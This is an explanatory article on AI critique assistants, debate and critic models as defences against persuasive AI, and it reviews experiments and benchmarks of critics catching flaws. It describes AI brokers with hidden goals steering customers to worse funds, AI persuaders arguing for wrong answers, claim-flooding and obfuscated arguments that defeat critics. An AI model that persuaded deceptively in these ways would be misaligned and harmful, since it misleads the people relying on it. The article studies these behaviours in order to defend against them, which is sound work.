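# AI-generated counterarguments and critique assistants as a defence against persuasive AI

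## What are critique assistants, and what are they meant to protect against?

A critique assistant shows AI-generated criticism of a claim or piece of advice to the person deciding whether to accept it. Researchers build and test these tools because other AI systems have become good at changing people's minds but do not always argue for what is true or in the listener's interest.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a critique assistant in an experiment where people chose one of three simulated investment funds, aiming for the highest return. Each fund had its own payoff probabilities and broker's fee, and an AI broker discussed the choice with them. In some conversations, the broker had a hidden goal of selling a fund that was worse for the customer but earned the broker a high fee. A second model read the conversation as it happened. In one case, it sent the user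 a private note pointing out that the broker kept pushing a fund called Harbor, overemphasized the floor and ceiling on Harbor's payoffs, and played down expected value (the average payoff, weighted by probability), which was higher for a fund called Anchor. The user was free to ignore the note.

The broker here is the *persuader*, the AI system or person trying to move someone towards a belief or a choice. The second model is the *critic*, and the user is the *judge*, who must decide after reading both. In some experiments, a weaker AI model acts as the judge. Without the critic, this would be what researchers call *consultancy*, where one AI system argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Anyone who asks a single chatbot for a recommendation is in roughly that position. If a second broker had argued for Anchor while the first argued for Harbor, this would have been a *debate*. The critic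 here does less than a debater, since it has no fund of its own to promote and can stay silent.

The critic can also raise a *false alarm*, a warning against sound advice. In another conversation, the broker was honest and favoured Anchor, but the critic still warned the user about leading questions. A user who heeds such a warning may end up with the worse fund.

### How persuasive AI systems are

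In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could out-argue people who are good at arguing. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, published the results in June, and added a follow-up survey in September.

In the three experiments on opinions, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The partner was either a human or one of six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect is the shift in agreement among the participants who chatted with it, minus the shift in the control group.

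The human persuaders included 132 ordinary crowd workers, the 87 best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 7.2 for the top tournament performers, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for the ordinary crowd workers. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of humans.

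Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by only one point, which was within the range of chance. Making the AI write shorter messages more slowly worked much better. The debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

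The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be perfect prediction) better than the number of *accurate* claims did (0.75). Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05). This is the study's most direct argument for a critic. If people can be swamped with claims and cannot tell which are false, a critic that checks claims as fast as the persuader makes them would help them identify the false ones.

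Fact-checking may protect people's opinions better than it protects their behaviour, though. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity raised them by 6.6 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation in its experiments between how well an approach changed attitudes and how well it changed behaviour. Information drove changes in attitudes but apparently not in behaviour. A critique assistant that catches every false statement might therefore fail to stop an AI from persuading someone to sign a petition.

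Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision. So the case for a critic is strongest when the person acts straight away, like the customer buying a fund. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and it is unclear how many people would spend 14 minutes talking to a persuasive chatbot unpaid.

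Policy proposals have no answer key, so these experiments cannot show whether people ended up closer to the truth, but a quiz can. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants ten two-option questions (trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts) and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, who was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model) or a human paid for successfully persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Participants knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

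When Claude and the paid humans argued for the right answer, participants agreed with Claude 88.6% of the time and with the humans 85.1% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 70.2% when they answered alone to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human.

When arguing for the wrong answer, Claude got people to agree 45.7% of the time, while the humans did so 35.4% of the time. Accuracy fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, had similar results. It misled people more often than the humans had, but was not measurably better than the humans at leading people to the truth.

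A tool that made people ignore Claude would have prevented a 15-point loss on the questions where it lied, but also a 12-point gain on the questions where it told the truth, so it would hardly be worth building. A useful tool would make people resist deceptive persuasion but not truthful persuasion.

People learned some resistance to persuasion without an assistant. Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each later one, though the decline was clear only where Claude argued for wrong answers. But the distrust people learned was indiscriminate. After a participant had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their agreement with Claude across all later questions fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The quiz also gave people an unusually good chance to learn suspicion, since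 Claude argued for the wrong answer on half of its ten questions, and they would get less practice in a single conversation about a pension.

Researchers disagree about why AI persuades. Liu and colleagues traced part of Claude's advantage to words of total conviction, such as "absolutely" and "completely". Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI systems used fewer such words than the humans did, and that the advantage remained after adjusting for them. A critique assistant should challenge the AI's claims if their number is what persuades people, but perhaps point out its tone if tone is the cause. The newer study used much stronger models and more skilled human opponents, which counts in favour of its explanation, but persuasion may work differently for policy arguments and trivia questions.

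One simple defence, which needs no critic, is to tell people that the machine is trying to persuade them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers told participants this before an AI argued against their conspiracy beliefs. Belief still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than without the announcement. This suggests that disclosure alone changes little, although participants' continued openness to the AI is not alarming in this case, since it was arguing them out of conspiracy theories. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found more encouraging results, in two experiments with 3,208 participants, for warnings that teach people something about AI persuasion. But a general warning still leaves the listener to work out which of some 37 claims to doubt.

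### The forms a critic can take

Critique assistants differ in what they write, who reads it and when, and whether they have to object.

| Form | What the critic does | Who sees it | When | Must it oppose? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuttal | Argues against the persuader's claim | The judge, and in a debate the persuader too | After the claim, or in turns with the persuader | Yes |
| Flaw-finding | Points to specific errors in an answer | The person checking the answer | Once the answer exists | No, it can report that it found nothing |
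| Private warning | Tells the user that the persuader may be manipulating them | The user only | During the conversation | No, it can stay silent |
| Two-sided summary | Sets out the case for and against | The reader | Before the decision | It must give an opposing case, though it need not endorse it |
| Devil's advocate | Argues against the option the group favours, whatever it believes | The whole group | During the discussion | Yes, by assignment |
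| Context note | Adds a short sourced correction or missing fact to a public post | Everyone who sees the post once the note is up | After publication | No, most posts need none |

A persuader in a debate can answer a bad rebuttal, but the broker in the fund case never sees the private warning, so an honest broker cannot correct a false alarm. A context note reaches many more people than a private warning, but it comes too late for those who have already read the post. A critic that must oppose will object to good advice as well as bad, so its objection alone is not evidence against the advice.

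### Where the idea came from

The proposal behind much of this work was meant for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, not for protecting the public. Developers train AI systems partly by having people judge the systems' behaviour, which fails once the behaviour is too complicated for people to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system point out what the person would miss.

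Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two AI agents receive a question and each state an answer. The agents take turns making short statements, then a human decides which of them said the most that was true and useful. One agent's win is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska, and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The human could not have listed all these considerations, but can follow one line of argument to its end. The scheme rests on their claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

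They supported it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that reads a question q and returns yes or no. Alone, H settles only questions that it can compute quickly (the class called P). Let one agent hand it an answer x to check, and H can settle any question of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x) says yes?" (the class NP). Let a second agent raise an objection y, and the question becomes whether some x survives every objection:

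∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further round adds another layer. If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, and both agents play perfectly, the same simple judge can settle any question in PSPACE. This class includes finding the best move in many board games and is thought to be far larger than NP.

The one machine experiment in "AI safety via debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six random pixels of a picture named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two agents, one honest and one lying, each committed to a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. The liar could choose its pixels but could not fake one, whereas a broker talking to a customer can make up evidence.

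Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. Two agents that have learned to expect a strong opponent should give honest answers from the start, so nobody needs to run the debate after training. A critique assistant, by contrast, has to work during a live conversation, against a persuader that another company may have built and that never trained against this critic. Its judge is whoever is in that conversation. Irving and colleagues already worried that human judges might believe whatever they want to hear, and a member of the public choosing an investment fund or a candidate has less time and more at stake than a trained supervisor.

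Later researchers extended the idea anyway. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on disputed claims about COVID-19, using judges who already held strong views. Wachowiak and colleagues likewise present their private warnings as part of research on supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers.

Whether any of these tools is worth having depends on three questions. The first is whether the critic improves judgement, so that the customer turns down Harbor when the broker is lying but still buys Anchor when the broker is honest. The second is whether it merely moves the customer's trust from one machine to another. A customer who obeys every warning looks well protected while the critic is right, but will also obey it when it is wrong, which is called over-reliance. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) gives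 some reason to worry about this, because people who had talked with a corrective chatbot believed less misinformation but gained no lasting skill at spotting it themselves. The third question is how capable the critic must be. A much weaker critic than the persuader could run on the customer's own phone, but if the critic has to match the persuader, the people most in need of protection will depend on whoever can afford the strongest models.

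## When does a rebuttal tell a listener anything?

A persuader can mislead people without lying, by choosing what to show them. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model costing less over its lifetime, fuel included. The figures may all be right, but the buyer learns little from them if the salesman could pick the fuel price, the number of years and the models to compare, because he could probably have drawn a similar chart for whichever furnace he wanted to sell.

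A salesman who admits to a drawback may still be exaggerating the case for his product. *Strategic Argumentation* models an expert whose listener can verify each argument but not how many arguments exist. A biased expert in this model always exaggerates the case for the option it prefers, yet still discloses some of the arguments against that option.

A critic can supply what the persuader left out. But the critic also chooses what to show, so hearing both may not be better than hearing only one.

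### When competition brings out the facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies speakers who can hide facts but can't forge them, and finds that the value of a second speaker depends on the listener. For example, a furnace buyer may know that the salesman has repair records and wants a sale. If he doesn't show her the records, she assumes they are terrible. A salesman with mediocre records therefore does better by showing them, and in the end only the seller of the worst furnace has any reason to withhold them. With a buyer this suspicious and well informed, one interested speaker may be enough to reveal the facts.

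The customer in the fund experiment was in a worse position, since the broker's goal was hidden from her. Milgrom and Roberts also consider an unsophisticated listener, who draws no conclusions from silence and learns only what speakers show her. Competition doesn't generally protect this listener, but it can if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. The condition in Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2011) is that, whatever the truth is, at least one speaker must want the listener to know it. The customer then only has to read what the brokers show her. If Anchor is the better fund, a broker who earns commission on Anchor will show her its expected value, and if Harbor is better, Harbor's broker will do the same.

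Nineteenth-century American newspapers worked a bit like this. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) describes the coverage of Crédit Mobilier, a scandal over bribes to congressmen, most of them Republican. Democratic and independent papers reported more of the key facts, while one Republican paper called the accusation a lie. Many people in large cities read several papers and could piece the story together. Someone who read only a Republican paper was much less likely to learn what had happened. The theory's conclusion doesn't apply to that reader, because it assumes that the listener hears every side.

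Opposed interests also don't help if each side can talk only about itself. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two companies that each sell a drug with a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company decides whether to reveal how well its own drug works for each patient. The companies' market shares are:

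| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company 1 stays silent | 25% each | Company 1 gets 40%, company 2 gets 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | Company 1 gets 20%, company 2 gets 40% | 34% each |

Both companies would gain if they both revealed their results, because some of the cautious patients would start buying. But each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. This changes if each company can also publish results about its rival's drug, because each would then want to do so. A critique assistant likewise needs access to facts about whatever the persuader is selling. If it can only recommend an alternative, it may leave the important facts hidden.

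Two further assumptions look shaky when the persuader is an AI system. One is that the listener can verify what she hears. The other, which Gentzkow and Kamenica note about their own model, is that no speaker can drown out another with useless messages. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation, some of them false. A critic therefore has to expose false claims as well as fill in omissions, and the listener has to notice its corrections among everything else on the screen.

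### Why two advocates may find more than one investigator

Milgrom and Roberts's speakers already have the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will make the effort to find them, and argue that two advocates may do this better than one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, explain why. A decision maker can change a policy in either of two directions or leave it alone. Evidence may exist for either change, and looking for each kind takes effort. She can't verify how hard anyone looked, so she can only base their pay on the decision.

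A single investigator is hard to motivate this way. If she pays him when the policy changes, he does best to stop as soon as he finds evidence for one side, because evidence for the other would cancel it out and lose him the fee. If she pays him when the policy stays the same, he can collect the fee without looking for evidence.

Two advocates don't have this problem, since each gets paid only if the decision goes their way. Suppose each search costs K and has probability x of turning up evidence. An advocate wins by finding something when the opponent finds nothing, which has probability x(1 − x). A fee of K/[x(1 − x)] therefore just covers the cost of the search on average. If x is one half, the fee is four times that cost.

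Beniers and colleagues show that timing complicates this. If both advocates search at once and one finds evidence early, the other can no longer win outright and may give up. If they take turns, the decision maker can see what the first advocate found and pay the second for bringing the decision back to neutral. A critic that answers a persuader's message is in this second position. If the model applies here, the critic should be rewarded for undoing an unjustified decision, even if it doesn't win the customer over to the opposite one. Taking turns is slower, though, which matters more in a live conversation than in setting a government budget.

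An AI critic doesn't mind effort the way a lawyer does. But developers train AI systems with rewards, and a reward that depends only on the judge's decision could create the same problem.

Economists don't agree that opposing advocates are always better than a neutral investigator. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) found that hearing two opposed parties beats an arbitrator's own investigation, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can choose which party has to prove its case. But *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) found that neither system is always better. In their model, the parties have better information, but the court compares only the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, whereas a neutral investigator averages all the evidence.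 This comparison can create false balance. If nine studies find that a supplement is harmful and one finds that it helps by the same amount, two advocates who each present one study will produce a tie.

### What a critic's objection is worth

Suppose half of a persuader's claims are false. A critic reads each claim and either reports a specific flaw or says it found none. It reports a flaw in 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. Out of 100 claims, it flags 40 of the 50 false ones and 10 of the 50 true ones. Since 40 of the 50 flagged claims are false, a reported flaw raises the probability that a claim is false from 0.5 to 0.8. Only 10 of the 50 unflagged claims are false, so a report of no flaw lowers that probability to 0.2.

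The same calculation in symbols, using Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence), is:

P(false | flaw reported) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The ratio of the two rates determines how much a reported flaw should change a listener's belief. This critic is four times as likely to report a flaw in a false claim as in a true one, so its report multiplies the odds that the claim is false by four.

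If the critic must rebut every claim, the ratio is one and the probability stays at 0.5. The listener can still learn from an obligatory rebuttal if she can tell good ones from bad. If she finds the critic's case convincing for 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones, a convincing rebuttal brings the probability back to 0.8, but she now has to judge the rebuttals herself. An optional rebuttal can help even someone who doesn't understand it, because the critic's decision to object is itself evidence.

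In the original proposal for debate, Irving and colleagues let both agents give the same answer, so an agent with no case can agree with its opponent. They also played an informal game in which two people argue about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, in front of a judge who can't see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge, and a debater who doesn't use that pixel to contest the opponent's claim about its colour has in effect conceded the claim. Their experiment with handwritten digits removed the option of agreeing by assigning one agent to lie.

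The share of claims that are false matters as much as the quality of the critic. In the table, only that share changes, and the critic's error rates stay the same.

| Share of claims that are false | Probability false after a reported flaw | Probability false after the critic finds nothing | Probability false after an obligatory rebuttal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
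| 10% | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

When one claim in ten is false, most of the critic's warnings are about true claims. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 80 of the 100 false ones and 180 of the 900 true ones. In a conversation with 37 claims, it would correctly flag about three and wrongly flag nearly seven. A user who believes every warning will reject a lot of good advice, and one who notices how often the critic is wrong may start ignoring it. In experiments where half of the persuader's answers are wrong, such as Liu and colleagues' quiz, a critic's warnings will look more reliable than they would be with a mostly honest adviser.

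The listener also needs to know the critic's error rates, which she can't work out from its warnings. If this critic flags 60% of true claims rather than 20%, its objection should raise her probability that the claim is false only from 0.5 to 0.57, but the warning would look the same. Researchers can measure the rates by running a critic on claims they already know to be true or false.

She can get by with a worse critic if she can check its objections. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 claims were false and the critic flagged 260. If her check confirms 90% of the flaws reported in false claims and 10% of those reported in true ones, 90 flagged claims remain, of which 72 are false. The probability that a remaining claim is false is back up to 0.8. Without her check, the critic would have to cut its false alarm rate from 20% to about 2% to do as well. A critic is therefore much more useful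 when it points to the line in a prospectus that contradicts the broker than when it warns that the broker "seems manipulative", which gives her nothing comparable to look up.

### Is a lie easier to refute than to sustain?

A rebuttal's value to a listener depends on critics finding convincing flaws in false claims much more often than in true ones. Irving and colleagues assume that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which is a reason to expect this. They present that assumption as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others.

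The main argument for debate is that a liar has to defend every part of his story against a critic who needs to find only one flaw. In the photograph game, an honest debater might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit this, so he says the picture shows a dog in grass and the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit more facts, until the dispute comes down to a single pixel that the honest debater can reveal. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult in this game once players knew how to play.

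They also give a mathematical example. A liar gives a false count of the prime numbers in a huge range, along with a count for its lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the critic says which. The liar then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, a range of a million numbers has shrunk to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime, rather than count all the primes in the range.

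This depends on the liar being unable to change his story. In the digit experiment, the honest agent's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% when the liar no longer had to commit to one digit at the start. A chatbot that drops a claim when challenged and moves on to another has the same freedom. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, judges also vote against any debater caught in a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that the best debaters should therefore never lie, provided that lies are easier to refute than truths when both sides argue as well as possible.

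A rebuttal may not always help a listener tell a true claim from a false one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which builds a formal model of debate, notes that in some debates misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. The simplest problem is a fact that nobody can show the judge. Irving and colleagues observe that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin, and a broker's claim about what "most of my clients" earned poses the same problem. A stronger persuader may also tell lies that a weaker critic can't refute. Even an equally strong critic may fail against what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as obfuscated arguments, in which the critic can do no better than guess where the flaw is.

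Forecasts are harder to check because the halving trick works on a long simulation only if each step follows with certainty from the one before, and forecasts involve chance. Irving and colleagues point out that a liar can choose the chance outcomes so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. The critic can reply with an equally plausible story that ends differently, but it can do the same against an honest forecast. It may therefore object to 80% of bad forecasts and 70% of good ones, in which case an objection would raise the listener's probability that a forecast is bad from 0.5 to only 0.53. Nobody can measure the critic's error rate on forecasts about 2040 until then.

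Many sound conclusions rest on a lot of weak evidence, but in Irving and colleagues' game, a debater loses if a single point is refuted. That would be unfair to someone whose case consists of twelve suggestive studies. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a critic can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated confidence in it. They admit that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

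Arguments about value judgements may have no fact that could settle them. Irving and colleagues accept that someone could trust debate on questions about cats and dogs but remain sceptical about using it for complex moral questions, partly because people may not give up moral views that are wrong. If a persuader says that a tax is unfair, a critic can check who pays it and how much. It can't check in the same way whether that is fair, and without an answer key, no one can calculate its false alarm rate.

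For questions like these, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In the holiday example, one agent could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare with any confidence. The other could defeat this by finding an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. A critic that could say "nobody knows this" would be useful against a confident forecast. But it would have to stay quiet when the persuader does know, because calling every claim uncertain is another way of rebutting everything.

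## Can AI critics find real flaws?

Researchers have measured critics' detection and false-alarm rates mostly on code and research papers, where they can plant an error and see whether the critic finds it.

### Prompting an ordinary model

The simplest critic is an ordinary language model told to look for errors, and the wording of its instructions strongly affects how many it finds. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in recent astrophysics and machine-learning papers and had AI systems review them. With a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11% of the errors in the machine-learning papers. A 978-line prompt that specified what to check raised this to 51%, and raised GPT-5.5's rate from 64% to 81%. A much shorter version of the detailed prompt worked about as well for GPT-5.5 across the two fields.

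Asking a model to look for errors also works better than asking it for a general review. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that a prompt focused on verification raised the detection rate of two open models from 12.1% to 22.2%.

### Training on human criticism

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) paid people to write criticisms of short summaries, then trained GPT-3-style models to write similar ones. In the main experiment, reviewers looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight AI-written criticisms to read. Reviewers with AI help found about 50% more flaws.

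Reviewers helped by an AI critic might simply accept bad criticisms, so Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a hidden flaw. Reviewers found the flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% without it. The summaries' writers considered 71% of the criticisms valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't. The 71% doesn't measure the critic's own accuracy, because the reviewers chose which of its suggestions to use.

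Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but their answers were also harder to criticise. People found no flaw in under 15% of the weakest models' summaries, compared with over 30% of the best models'. On summaries, the models' ability to criticise improved faster than their answers became harder to criticise. This pattern was less clear on artificial tasks such as alphabetising words, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think it was a general law.

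The models could also sometimes detect that an answer was bad without being able to explain why, and this gap between detection and explanation didn't clearly shrink as the models grew.

Later work found that a critic trained only on examples can be too lenient. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to check each step of its own reasoning. After training on examples, the model accepted 94.3% of correct steps but caught only 31.1% of wrong ones. About a fifth of the steps were wrong, so in 100 steps it would flag about six wrong ones and five correct ones, and miss 14 wrong ones. A step it didn't flag still had about a 15% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% before checking. Adding a reward for accurate criticism raised the share of wrong steps caught to 57.3%. *RefCritic* (2025) also found that training on examples wasn't enough, and rewarded its critic both for correct verdicts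 and for feedback that helped another model improve its answer.

### Training on planted errors

People who train a critic may miss flaws themselves, or be unable to tell whether an obscure criticism is right. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors explained each bug and were asked to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention. OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Versions trained without the planted bugs did much worse.

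CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Raters preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. The 63% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, since CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs. However, raters' preferences depend partly on style.

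McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, a human reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped, because only the 24% figure is limited to answers CriticGPT had flagged.

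CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than humans did, though less often than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this by generating 28 candidate critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

R + λn

where R is a learned quality score, n is the number of passages the critique objects to, and λ is a setting the researchers choose. A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but include more false ones. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for training. *MMPCBench* (2026) found a similar trade-off in newer models when it compared 639 flawed questions with valid versions of them. Models that caught more of the flaws could also raise more false alarms.

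Human contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques managed this trade-off better than the AI critics did alone, since they were about as thorough as CriticGPT and made fewer false or trivial complaints. Contractors working without CriticGPT made fewer still, but their critiques were much less thorough. All the contractors were experienced programmers who could run the code, so someone choosing a pension may not be able to filter a critic's claims as well.

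### Self-play, and what refutation adds

A critic can also learn by arguing against itself. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, debate questions about short stories, with each copy defending one of two answers. The judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the speeches and their quotations. At each turn, the model wrote two possible speeches, and the researchers played out the debate from each. They trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's answer. This training didn't use the correct answers.

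The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved. The debaters also learned to quote almost twice as much of the story. Models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent quoted less as training went on, and the judge's accuracy did not improve.

Arnesen and colleagues then tested how much of debate's advantage came from refutation by comparing debate with three forms of consultancy, in which speakers never saw an opposing argument.

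| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Two speeches for one answer, which is right half the time | 68% |
| Unopposed speeches for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Unopposed speeches for both answers, read together | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can reply to the other | 77% |

Refutation may not explain even the two-point gap between the last two rows. The speakers could reply to each other in only one of them, but the debaters had also trained against an opponent, while the consultants hadn't. Judges were also as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-round debates.

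Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from hearing a case for the other answer. A stronger model might refute better than Llama 3 8B, and a human judge might make more use of refutations. But the result suggests that a critique assistant should present evidence for the other answer as well as criticise what the persuader said.

### How many errors critics catch now

By 2025, ordinary models could check whole research papers. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to list errors in published AI papers, then to remove mistaken criticisms. The researchers examined 316 of the remaining criticisms and confirmed 263. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted errors.

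GPT-5 did worse on *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which used papers with a planted error that undermined one of their main claims. The model identified the passage containing the error 19.2% of the time with three guesses and 39.1% with ten, so a reader would have to check ten passages for about a two-in-five chance of finding it.

The strongest systems in 2026 tests caught more. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, combines several models with computer algebra, code and a step that reads cited papers. It did best on astrophysics, while GPT-5.5 with the long prompt did best on machine learning. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of them.

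| Test | Critic | Planted errors caught | Flags that were false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bianchi and colleagues, AI papers | GPT-5 checker | 60% of 90 | 17% of 316 |
| Xi and colleagues, AI papers | GPT-5, ten guesses | 39% | Not measured |
| Litvak, psychology papers | GPT-5.5 | 71% of 100 | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics papers | Skepthical | 71% of 177 | 3% of 106 |
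| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine-learning papers | GPT-5.5, long prompt | 81% of 180 | 13% of 69 |

The last column gives the share of the critic's flags that were wrong, not the share of true claims it flagged, so it depends partly on how many errors there were. Bianchi and colleagues checked flags only in papers where GPT-5 had reported a potentially serious mistake, and the share of false flags might well have been higher in papers with fewer errors. Skepthical's 3% may also be too low, because its own mathematics module determined which mathematical flags were false, and ambiguous flags didn't count against any system.

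A high catch rate can be misleading without false-alarm figures. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, while the system that caught only 30 errors made 125. Nobody checked whether the comments that didn't match a planted error were correct.

Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) warns that errors written by language models may be the kind that language models notice. When the researchers audited a sample of their planted errors, only 82.5% were valid, so a critic can lose marks for not flagging something that isn't wrong.

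Using several critics helps. Litvak's systems missed different errors, so together they caught 93 of the 100. But AI critics' broader criticisms may overlap more. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models reviewing cancer research tended to mention the same limitations as one another, while human experts mentioned different ones.

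*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that a critic can accurately predict when an AI agent will fail and still make outcomes worse, if its interventions disrupt more tasks than they rescue. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) therefore recommends comparing results with and without the critic before relying on it.

### What can be checked

These tests mostly use errors that someone can check by running code, redoing a calculation, comparing two passages or opening a cited source. Even among these errors, critics are more reliable on some kinds than others. Zubeldia and colleagues' checks rejected 30% of the leading systems' mathematical flags on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers. They rejected only 3% of flags about general issues, such as a contradiction between a paper's methods and results.

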